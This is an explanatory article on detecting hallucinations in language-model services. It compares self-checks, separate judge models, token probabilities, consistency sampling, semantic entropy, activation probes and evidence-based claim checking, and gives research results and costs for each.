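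More reasoning is not always better. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident about climate and health. However, the models' task was to estimate how confident experts are in a given statement, which is quite different from judging their own answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models remain overconfident on factual questions, including an example in which the model stated a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer.

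Companies that run their own models can reduce the problem through training, but those that rent a model usually have to accept the confidence it states. The same paper trained Qwen3-14B to state a confidence that matched a probe of its activations. The average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of question used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other questions. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. Prompting alone did not produce reliable decisions, but reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's macro F1 from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science.

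### What the judge lets through

Nothing in the wording of the napping citation is wrong. The names are ordinary, the journal publishes such work and the year is believable. To reject it, a judge would need information that the article doesn't exist, and a model with that information would probably not have invented the citation. Redoing the task exposed the faulty multiplication, but here it may just produce the same citation or another invented one.

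The advantage of checking over answering depends on the task. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* Checking helped most with mathematics, logic and sudoku. It helped less with questions about science, society and common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Hallucinated facts mostly belong to the second group, so this kind of detector is less helpful for catching them.

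*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe version of the problem in six small models that answer questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh context, they accepted on average 71% of the wrong ones, a recall of only 29%. When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. These models have about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the 71% should not be used as an estimate for a frontier chatbot. The repeated errors are still consistent with the citation case, in which a second attempt by the same model is unlikely to supply a fact it lacks.

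A judge may also respond to how an answer reads. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position in a comparison among the known biases of judge models. When the judge sees only one answer, position can't matter but length can. In a 2024 experiment that Song cites, Doddapaneni and colleagues gave five judge models 2,400 answers deliberately made worse, and on average the judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. When Jin and colleagues replaced the medical image with a similar one, the models still accepted two-thirds of the answers they had wrongly accepted before, which suggests that they were often judging whether the answer sounded right. Some of the replacement images may have supported the same verdict, so it is uncertain how often this happened.

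The verdict also depends on how the service asks. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, P(True) stayed around 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and adding 20 examples made it reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration much more than they improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. In a related test, replacing one option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and worse calibrated. Song found that hiding the original request from the reviewers raised the F1 of two weaker ones by two or three points and barely changed that of the strongest, though these differences may be noise. A company's threshold is therefore valid only for the prompt and model it was set for. Changing either can suddenly alter the number of flags, even if the ranking of the answers stays much the same.

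### When a separate judge adds information

If a model tends to accept its own wrong answers, a different model should catch more of them. In Jin and colleagues' study, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a model that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% to 93% of its own. The odds ratios allow for some models being more lenient judges and some models' wrong answers being more convincing.

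A judge's apparent preference for its own answers may come mostly from not knowing which answer is correct. A model's own errors are all on questions that it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions that it can answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated this explanation from favouritism by taking comparisons between a judge's own inferior answer and a better one, then replacing the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. A judge that favours itself should vote for the replacement less often. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges voted for the replacements nearly as often as for their own answers, and uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. Only about half of the re-examined earlier findings remained statistically significant.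 Letting the judge reason before voting did little to reduce the remaining bias.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also found no sign that models are worse at judging their own output. Two models ranked both their own output and each other's, and each did slightly better on its own (0.62 and 0.64) than the other model did on the same items (0.59 both times). Both differences could be due to chance. The result also doesn't rule out a penalty for judging one's own work, since a difference in ability between the models could have cancelled it out.

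If favouritism were the main problem, a company could buy any other model as a judge. If the main problem is missing knowledge, it needs a judge with knowledge that the model that wrote the answer lacks.

Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of a judge as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 81, of which 63 (78%) are right, a gain of eight percentage points. If the judge accepted only 40% of the wrong answers, the gain would be 14 points. In the experiments, judges from a different model family brought the largest gains, and models judging their own answers brought the smallest. The more closely the judge's own solutions resembled the answering model's, the more wrong answers the judge accepted.

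Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because these models already check their work while answering. They searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from two older model families. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, but the explanation should apply at least as well to current frontier models, nearly all of which reason before answering.

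Of these experiments, Song's used models closest to the current ones. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for the same number of reviews by Claude alone, which had written the documents. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reviewed no better than Claude. Song also could not verify that the records of Claude's reviews were unedited model output, and planted errors in software documents may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own hallucinations.

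A separate judge is therefore worth trying when it is at least as capable as the model that wrote the answer and comes from another developer. It will help with the napping citation only if it can recall the literature better than that model. Two models trained on much the same public text may both rate the citation to Hartmann and Liu as plausible.

### What it costs

A self-check or a separate judge usually adds one call per answer, and the price of that call depends mainly on how much the checking model writes. For a 100-token question and a 300-token answer, a true-or-false check reads a little over 400 tokens and writes one. A judge that reasons for 500 tokens before its verdict writes more than the answer contains. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) puts the cost of a judge that writes out a rating or critique at 10 to 100 times that of a single reading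 pass.

A small judge is cheaper, but the savings may not be worth it, given how Mistral-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash performed. Stated confidence costs the least, since requesting a number along with the answer adds only a few tokens. If the model reasons before answering, the service has already paid for the reasoning that makes the number more informative.

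## Measuring the model's own uncertainty

A model may rate its confidence in the invented napping citation at 85 out of 100 even though it had little basis for choosing "Hartmann" over a dozen other surnames. Detectors can measure its uncertainty without asking it for a rating. They can check whether the surname had a low probability, whether the model names different authors when it gets the question again, and whether its internal activations differ from those behind a citation it has learned. These detectors use no outside documents, so they work best on errors about which the model is in some way unsure.

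### Token probabilities

Suppose the citation starts with six tokens, and the model gave them these probabilities as it wrote (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Hartmann | and | Liu | ( | 2014 | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole string, 0.014. That product shrinks with every token, so a long answer would always look riskier than a short one. The length-normalised probability removes this effect by taking the geometric mean. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, write it as

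p̄ = exp[(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ],

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t given the question and the tokens before it. The six logarithms add up to −4.28 and average −0.71, so p̄ is 0.49. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, use the average itself with its sign reversed, 0.71. Exponentiating that number gives the perplexity, 2.04, which is 1 ÷ 0.49.

The minimum-probability score uses only the least likely token, here "Liu" at 0.20. If the risk score is one minus the probability, the same citation scores 0.51 by the first method and 0.80 by the second.

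The difference grows as the citation continues. Suppose 14 more tokens follow for the title and the journal, each with a probability of 0.95 because they are easy to predict from the question. The length-normalised probability rises to 0.78, although the probabilities of the authors' names have not changed. The minimum stays at 0.20. But a long answer is more likely to contain a harmless word with a low probability, so one unusual adjective can lower the minimum and make a sound paragraph look risky.

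Both scores also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that always names Brasília as Brazil's capital may still be about equally likely to start its answer with "Brasília" or "The capital". Its first token could then have a probability of 0.5, the same as if the model were equally likely to name either of two cities.

This matters less in short answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) scored names, dates and other specific details by their most surprising token, which is close to the minimum-probability score. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.90 on trivia questions, but 0.76 for details in long factual answers and 0.65 for those in long medical answers. The scores take almost no extra computation, so they are worth trying first in a service that gives short answers and has access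 to token probabilities.

### Asking the same question several times

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, needs only the model's text. After the model answers, the service asks the same question up to 20 more times and compares each sentence of the first answer with each new answer. One version has a language model decide whether the new answer supports the sentence, and another uses a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions. The sentence's risk score is the average of the comparison results. If 17 of 20 new answers name other authors, the sentence that credits Hartmann and Liu scores about 0.85.

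The service has to sample at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the repeated answers would be nearly identical.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) notes that SelfCheckGPT cannot locate an error within a sentence. "The study appeared in the *Journal of Sleep Research* in 2014" gets one score, whether the journal or the year is wrong.

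Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it as a hallucination detector in 2024. The detector puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Hartmann and Liu wrote it" and "The authors are Hartmann and Liu" count as one answer. It then computes

H = −Σ p ln p,

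where p is the share of the samples in each group. (With access to token probabilities, a detector can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting.)

Suppose six of ten samples name Hartmann and Liu, three name Hartmann and Lin, and one names Becker.

| Group | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and Liu | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Hartmann and Lin | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Becker | 0.1 | 0.23 |
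| Entropy | | 0.90 |

If all ten samples agree, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is zero. If all ten differ, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30.

Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question more than about the answer the customer receives. If the service had sent "Becker" and then drawn these ten samples, the entropy would be 0.90, the same as if it had sent "Hartmann and Liu". SelfCheckGPT would distinguish the two answers, because nine of the ten samples disagree with "Becker" and only four with "Hartmann and Liu".

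Ten samples can also be too few to reveal variation in a model's answers. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, all ten samples will still match about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so an entropy of zero doesn't prove that the model would always give the same answer.

Sampling more answers does not always make detection more accurate. On trivia with Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.91 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers. Two scores that need only one answer, the most surprising token and the entropy of the next-token distribution, reached 0.90 and 0.94. On mathematics problems, semantic entropy reached 0.85, while the single-answer scores reached 0.71 and 0.78, respectively. This is likely because the same solution can be worded in many ways, which lowers token probabilities without changing the final result.

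### What sampling costs, and cheaper versions

*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of generating several responses at 5 to 10 times that of a single answer. For a 300-token answer, ten samples add 3,000 tokens. The service can generate them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. Grouping the samples adds work, since ten samples form 45 pairs and the detector may have to check each pair in both directions.

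Much of the text generated this way is repeated. When Gao and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-2-7B, more than 70% of pairs of answers began with the same words, and these shared openings made up over a quarter of all the words. Their method stores the computation for text already generated and reuses it when a new sample starts the same way. It also makes the model less random on words that contribute little to the answer's meaning, so more of the text matches. Generation became up to three times faster with no loss of AUROC. A company that rents its model can't use this method, because it requires control over how the model generates text.

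Another way to reduce computation is to check only the key facts. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker et al., 2025) picks out names, dates and numbers from an answer. For each one, a small model writes a question, a language model answers it, and a judge compares the new answer with the original. In the paper's example, the original text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the model gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the detector flags the years but not the country. If the facts match, a second test still flags the fact when the five most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

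The method used an average of 3.8 calls per question, against 20 for SelfCheckGPT, but the saving in time was proportionally smaller. With Llama-3.1-8B, it took 9.5 seconds per question, compared with 13.4 for the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a language model. Accuracy was similar on question answering, where the method won three of six comparisons, tied one and lost two. SelfCheckGPT did better on biographies with both models tested. Checking single facts can also introduce errors. A question such as "Who was the building named after?" doesn't identify the building, so a mismatch may come from the question rather than the answer.

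In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) used one extra call to ask the question again, but made the model's reply start with "I am not sure but it could be". On one set of questions, 88% of the right answers stayed the same, compared with 45% of the wrong ones. A detector that flagged every changed answer would have had a recall of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, which is respectable for one extra call. However, they tested only text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and newer models may respond differently to the phrase.

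Semantic entropy can also be estimated without drawing extra samples. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it from the model's activations during a single answer. According to Obeso and colleagues, the prediction is competitive with sampling but somewhat less accurate.

### Reading the model's activations

That classifier is a probe, but most probes predict directly whether an answer is wrong. To train one, researchers have a model answer many questions, label each answer as right or wrong, and save the activations from one layer of the network. They then fit a weight for each activation so that wrong answers get high scores:

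risk = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

Probes add little delay because the model has to compute h anyway. In Llama-3.3-70B, h contains 8,192 numbers, so a probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 70 billion. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) points out that a probe can also run before the model has written anything. If the probe predicts a hallucination, the service could look up the question instead of letting the model answer from memory.

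Obeso and colleagues built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They prompted models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it supported, unsupported or lacking enough information to judge. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations and trained the probes on the results to score every token.

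Often only one token in a detail is wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002", so the training gradually shifted its focus to the highest-scoring token in each detail. At least one token had to score high in an invented detail, while every token had to score low in a sound one. A second version also trained small adapters inside the language model, which improved detection but could alter what the model wrote. Penalising such changes during training kept the text nearly the same and reduced accuracy only slightly.

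The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first number is the AUROC, and the percentage is the recall at a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Test | Next-token entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (30%) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 (24%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 (55%) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
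| Mathematics | 0.69 (32%) | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

On long answers, the probes found 72% of hallucinated details, about twice as many as semantic entropy found at the same false-alarm rate. But if a long answer contained 40 names and dates, five of them invented, the probe would flag three or four of the invented ones and about as many of the 35 correct ones, so about half the flagged details would be correct. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

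Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes also learned mainly from false details, but many errors connect true details in a false way. For example, "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" names a real person and a real drug but falsely links them.

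*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that token-level probes on Qwen2.5-7B clearly outperformed entropy and perplexity on long texts. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses two probes. The first finds where a name or other detail begins and ends, and the second classifies the whole detail as hallucinated or not, so that two halves of a surname don't get different labels.

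A company that rents a closed model can't read its activations, but it may still be able to use a probe. Obeso and colleagues passed one model's answers through another and applied the second model's probe to them. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was used on its own model's answers. The company would have to run an open model and pay for an extra reading pass. The probe would also measure how the open model processes the text rather than the uncertainty of the model that wrote it, which makes the method more like a judge model without a written verdict. The tests covered only models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and probes did worse on the output of larger models, so a probe on a small open model may be less accurate on a frontier model's answers.

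### Why probes transfer poorly

A probe learns whatever separates the wrong answers from the right ones in its training data, which may have little to do with truth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case of this in RAGTruth, the benchmark of answers based on documents. On one of its three tasks, writing text from structured data, LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summaries.

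The researchers wrote a rule that labelled every answer to the structured-data task as hallucinated and every other answer as sound. The rule used only the task, not the content of the answer, but its AUROC was 0.71, slightly above the 0.70 of SAPLMA, one of the best probes in OpenHalDet. A probe could use the same shortcut, since the structured data had a distinctive format that a simple classifier could recognise perfectly from the activations. The researchers' own linear probe scored 0.80 on the three tasks together but only 0.64 to 0.69 on each separately.

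The probes' performance fell close to chance on another dataset, SQuAD, where the linear probe scored 0.51 and SAPLMA 0.55. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset, and the training tasks had included question answering, so training on a similar task did not guarantee transfer.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers an explanation. Probes forced to rely on few activations used almost entirely different ones for different tasks. Related tasks overlapped more, and probes transferred better between them.

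Benchmark design can hide the problem. *PARALLAX* (2026) notes that HaluEval puts the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt, which lets a detector learn from differences in wording.

Obeso and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their probes worked on medical answers and mathematics without being trained on either. This may be partly because the training data included long answers on many subjects as well as short trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. Varied, long training examples seem to help, but they are expensive to label, and the results do not show that training on them would also work for summaries or code.

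Probes are not always the best choice even on familiar kinds of data. In *Detection Without Correction*, simple confidence scores from the model's output beat probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters. Obeso and colleagues similarly found that next-token entropy beat the simple probe on trivia with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 to 0.92. The case for probes is strongest for long answers, where token probabilities do badly and sampling takes a lot of computation.

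### Wrong and certain

If the model has wrongly learned that Hartmann and Liu wrote the study, perhaps from an error repeated across many web pages, it may give their names high probability and repeat them in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be for a correct citation. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations caused by learned errors from those caused by missing knowledge, excessive randomness or failure to follow the source, which often produce measurable uncertainty. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also describes errors from wrong knowledge as confident and self-consistent, and recommends checking them against outside evidence.

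Models can also be certain of a wrong answer when they know the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly several times and asked the same questions again in slightly different settings. One prompt imitated a child who wanted help with a school project. Some answers were now wrong, and in 10% to 40% of those cases the model's certainty was above the researchers' threshold.

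In October 2025, a larger study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly six times out of six. They then changed the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to be truthful or an ordinary request for help, and the models got between 3% and 14% of these questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful it answered "Arctic fox".

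The researchers measured a model's certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations were on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. With Mistral-7B on one dataset, the figure was 40% by token probability but 20% by semantic entropy, so sampling revealed some uncertainty that the first token's probability did not reflect.

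The 9% to 43% is a share of the hallucinations on questions the models could answer, not of all hallucinations. If a model gets 5% of such questions wrong and is certain of its wrong answer in a quarter of those cases, these errors affect about one such question in 80. The count leaves out questions on which the model had learned a false answer, because the model would have failed the first stage. The share of errors made with certainty in a service could therefore be higher or lower.

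Errors made with high certainty overlapped across different prompts more than equally large random samples of errors did, so they are not just random noise around the threshold. For Mistral-7B, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 41%, compared with 14% for the random samples.

The later stages of training seem to make confident errors more common. Huang and colleagues compared five base models, which had only been through pretraining, with versions trained to follow instructions. On about 22,000 factual questions, the base models each made between 38 and 104 errors with a length-normalised probability of at least 0.95, while the instruction-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061. The chat prompt format accounted for part of the increase, but much of it remained when the researchers removed the format.

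Sampling did little to expose these confident errors. At a temperature of 0.7, 68% of Mistral-7B's errors were stable, with the model repeating the same false name, and the correct name appeared in only about 7% of the new samples. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. The second figure can't hold for ordinary questions in general, because Obeso and colleagues measured 0.91 on trivia with an instruction-tuned Llama. The lower figure probably reflects the focus on highly confident answers, where agreement between samples also scored only 0.52 to 0.54.

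### Whether probes catch these errors

Probes catch some of the errors that the model is certain about. In *HACK*, methods based on certainty detected hallucinations well in general but did much worse on these errors, while a probe did only slightly worse. Simhi and colleagues then trained a probe on data that deliberately overrepresented these errors. It did better still, outperforming existing methods by 1% to 5%, but it also missed many of them.

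Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 in the middle and late layers of a version of Mistral-7B trained on human preferences. If we again assume bell-shaped scores, they would catch about 41% to 46% of the confident errors at a 10% false-alarm rate, compared with about 11% for a detector with an AUROC of 0.52 and 10% for random flagging. The probes would therefore catch many of the confident errors that sampling misses, but more than half would still reach the customer.

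Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, looked for errors that persist however someone asks the question. They tried up to 30 rewordings with different instructions and settings on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. An error counted as persistent if the model never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt. Of the wrong answers, 36% were persistent when none of the instructions invited doubt. The share fell to 4% when one instruction told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, because they then admitted doubt in most of the other cases.

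On average, the seven uncertainty-based detectors in the study missed half of that last 4%, compared with 36% of the errors that some rewording corrected. Results varied widely, so the average may not describe any one detector well. On persistent errors, detectors that used the model's internal activations did best, and those that relied on its written output did worst. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent success of hallucination detectors comes from flagging questions on which the model would have expressed doubt anyway. A company could get some of that benefit by instructing the model that it may answer "I don't know", before paying for any detector.

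All of these experiments used models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is uncertain. They also tested the probes on the same kind of questions used to train them. Because probes can transfer so badly, a company that wants one for errors the model makes with certainty should collect examples from its own service. This will be slow because such errors are rare and the other detectors don't flag them.

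### Sound answers that differ

Measuring uncertainty can also lead to the opposite mistake, flagging a correct answer. Suppose a pupil asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, and ten samples give 13 four times, 17 three times, 11 twice and 19 once. All ten answers are right, but their semantic entropy is 1.28, well above the 0.90 of the invented citation. A threshold low enough to flag the citation would flag the prime number too.

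Requests for a recipe, a business name or a summary have many acceptable answers. Token probabilities can also mislead here, since a model choosing among many good names for a bakery will give each one a low probability. SelfCheckGPT's result depends on how it compares answers. If one answer is "13 is prime" and another is "17 is prime", the version that looks for contradictions may let the answer pass because the two are consistent. The version that checks whether one answer supports the other may flag it.

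Differences in detail can cause false alarms even when there is only one right answer. "March 2014" implies "2014", but "2014" does not imply "March 2014", so a strict grouping rule would count them as two meanings. Vague questions can also cause false alarms. If someone asks when the war ended, the model may give the correct date for a different war each time.

Correct answers to closed questions can also look uncertain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found low certainty in many correct answers, even though it included only questions that the models repeatedly answered correctly. In Joo and colleagues' experiment, about one in eight correct answers changed when the reply began with an expression of doubt. These figures come from questions with a single right answer, and false alarms are presumably more common on open questions.

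A company can reduce these false alarms by choosing which requests to check. It could use consistency sampling for dates, prices and citations, and skip it for slogans and recipes. Answers that mix the two kinds of content need to be checked in parts. If a travel assistant suggests a museum and gives its opening hours, the suggestion can reasonably change from one sample to the next, but the hours for a given museum should not. The detector would have to keep the museum fixed and sample only the hours, much as Gupta and colleagues ask about one fact at a time.

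## Checking claims against outside evidence

Most of the detectors described so far miss errors that a model makes confidently. External verification can still catch them, because it compares the answer with evidence from outside the model, such as a company's help pages, a database or the web. If no catalogue lists the napping study by Hartmann and Liu, the detector can flag the citation however confidently the model gave it. But the detector can fail to find the right evidence or misinterpret it.

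Suppose a travel assistant gives this answer about an invented museum:

> The Harbour Museum opened in 1987 and is free for under-18s. It closes at 8 p.m. on Thursdays. Local families consider it the best museum in the city.

According to its website, the museum opened in 1987, is free for under-16s, and closes at 18:00 on most days and 20:00 on Thursdays.

A typical checker first splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false separately. It rewrites any claim that depends on the surrounding text, so "It closes at 8 p.m. on Thursdays" becomes "The Harbour Museum closes at 8 p.m. on Thursdays". It then looks for evidence on each claim and decides whether that evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.

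| Claim | Evidence on the website | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Harbour Museum opened in 1987. | Opening year 1987 | Supported |
| The Harbour Museum is free for under-18s. | Free entry for under-16s | Contradicted |
| The Harbour Museum closes at 8 p.m. on Thursdays. | Thursday closing time 20:00 | Supported |
| Local families consider the Harbour Museum the best museum in the city. | None | Not settled |

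Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. A strict service flags the answer if any claim lacks support, while a more lenient one flags it only if the evidence contradicts a claim. A service could also flag the answer when the share of unsupported claims, here two out of four, exceeds a set limit. That rule can miss a single dangerous mistake in a long answer, since one wrong drug dose among 40 sound claims is under 3% of the total.

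### Splitting the answer

A whole sentence is often too large a unit to check. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported facts. Checking smaller pieces can expose a single wrong detail in an otherwise sound text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that their company sells on summaries of full-length news articles. The checker correctly judged 15 summaries that one of its component models misjudged when given the whole summary at once. In eight of these cases, checking sentence by sentence isolated the error.

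Language models now split answers into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One misstated the answer, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 segments, five of them slight changes of meaning. Correcting the splits hardly changed the average score. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that 99% of the claims extracted by a splitter called Claimify followed from the original text.

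A claim that the splitter leaves out is a bigger problem, because no later step will check it. If the splitter dropped "free for under-18s", the detector would find no contradicted claim in the museum answer. An error can also be missed when the splitter leaves two claims together. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes checkers that accepted claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts. "The museum opened in 1987 and is free for under-18s" might pass because the year matches the evidence.

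*The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that splitting claims too finely can remove context. The claim about local families could become "The Harbour Museum is the best museum in the city", which is a different claim. Sentences from real text also often need context to be understood. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used a language model to discard those that were ambiguous or unverifiable without context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". The filter removed about 42% of the statements.

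### Comparing the answer with a supplied document

When a service gives the model documents to answer from, the checker can use those documents as evidence. Checking is still needed because models add unsupported claims even when they have the source. In an October 2026 test by the company Vectara, which Hobbs and Hinson cite, the latest models from four large developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when they summarised supplied texts.

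One option is an entailment model, which checks whether one text follows from another. Given the museum's website and a claim, it returns either a verdict on whether the website supports the claim or a probability that it does. These models can be small. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of about 29,300 claims with source documents, *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 78.1% for a model with one billion parameters, compared with 77.4% for MiniCheck, an established checker with seven billion parameters. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound claims that the detector passes, so chance is 50%. The smaller model reasons before giving its verdict, and a version trained without reasoning scored only 57.5%.

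A token-level classifier needs no splitting. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes one that reads the documents, the question and the answer together, up to 4,096 tokens in all. It gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a marked passage. In the museum answer, it should mark "under-18s". The larger version has 396 million parameters and can check roughly 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. Kovács and Recski trained and tested it on RAGTruth, a set of about 18,000 answers in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. The table shows how well it identified answers containing a hallucination.

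| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 66% | 75% | 70% |
| Writing from structured data | 90% | 87% | 89% |
| Summaries | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| All three | 80% | 78% | 79% |

A prompted GPT-4-turbo had an overall F1 of 63%, with 98% recall but only 47% precision. Results on writing from structured data raise LettuceDetect's overall score considerably, because hallucinations are most common in that task, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. LettuceDetect missed nearly half of the hallucinated summaries, and its F1 for marking the exact passages was 59%, measured by character overlap.

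A judge model can also do the comparison if the service includes the document in the judge's prompt. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge* (Biswas and Vernier) describes how Datadog, a monitoring software company, built such a judge. The prompt tells the judge to list every disagreement between the document and the answer, with a quotation from each. In the museum example, the judge would pair "under-18s" with "under-16s". It labels each disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim, and customers can ignore the unsupported claims. The judge can withdraw a disagreement if the two quotations turn out to agree.

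Datadog's checker makes two model calls. In the first, the judge can reason in any format. In the second, a smaller model converts the result into fixed fields, and ordinary code computes the decision from those fields. The prompt calls the document "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer" so that the judge treats the document as the authority. The design assumes the document is correct.

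On November 15, 2026, the top five checkers on the public LLM-AggreFact leaderboard scored within one point of each other, the best at about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson report the same score for their own system. Scores vary far more between the benchmark's 11 datasets, from about 60% on expert questions to about 90% on checking steps of reasoning. One commercial model that Hobbs and Hinson tested alone caught 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 11% of supported ones, averaged over the datasets. At those rates, in a service where 5% of claims are unsupported, about a quarter of the claims it flagged would be unsupported.

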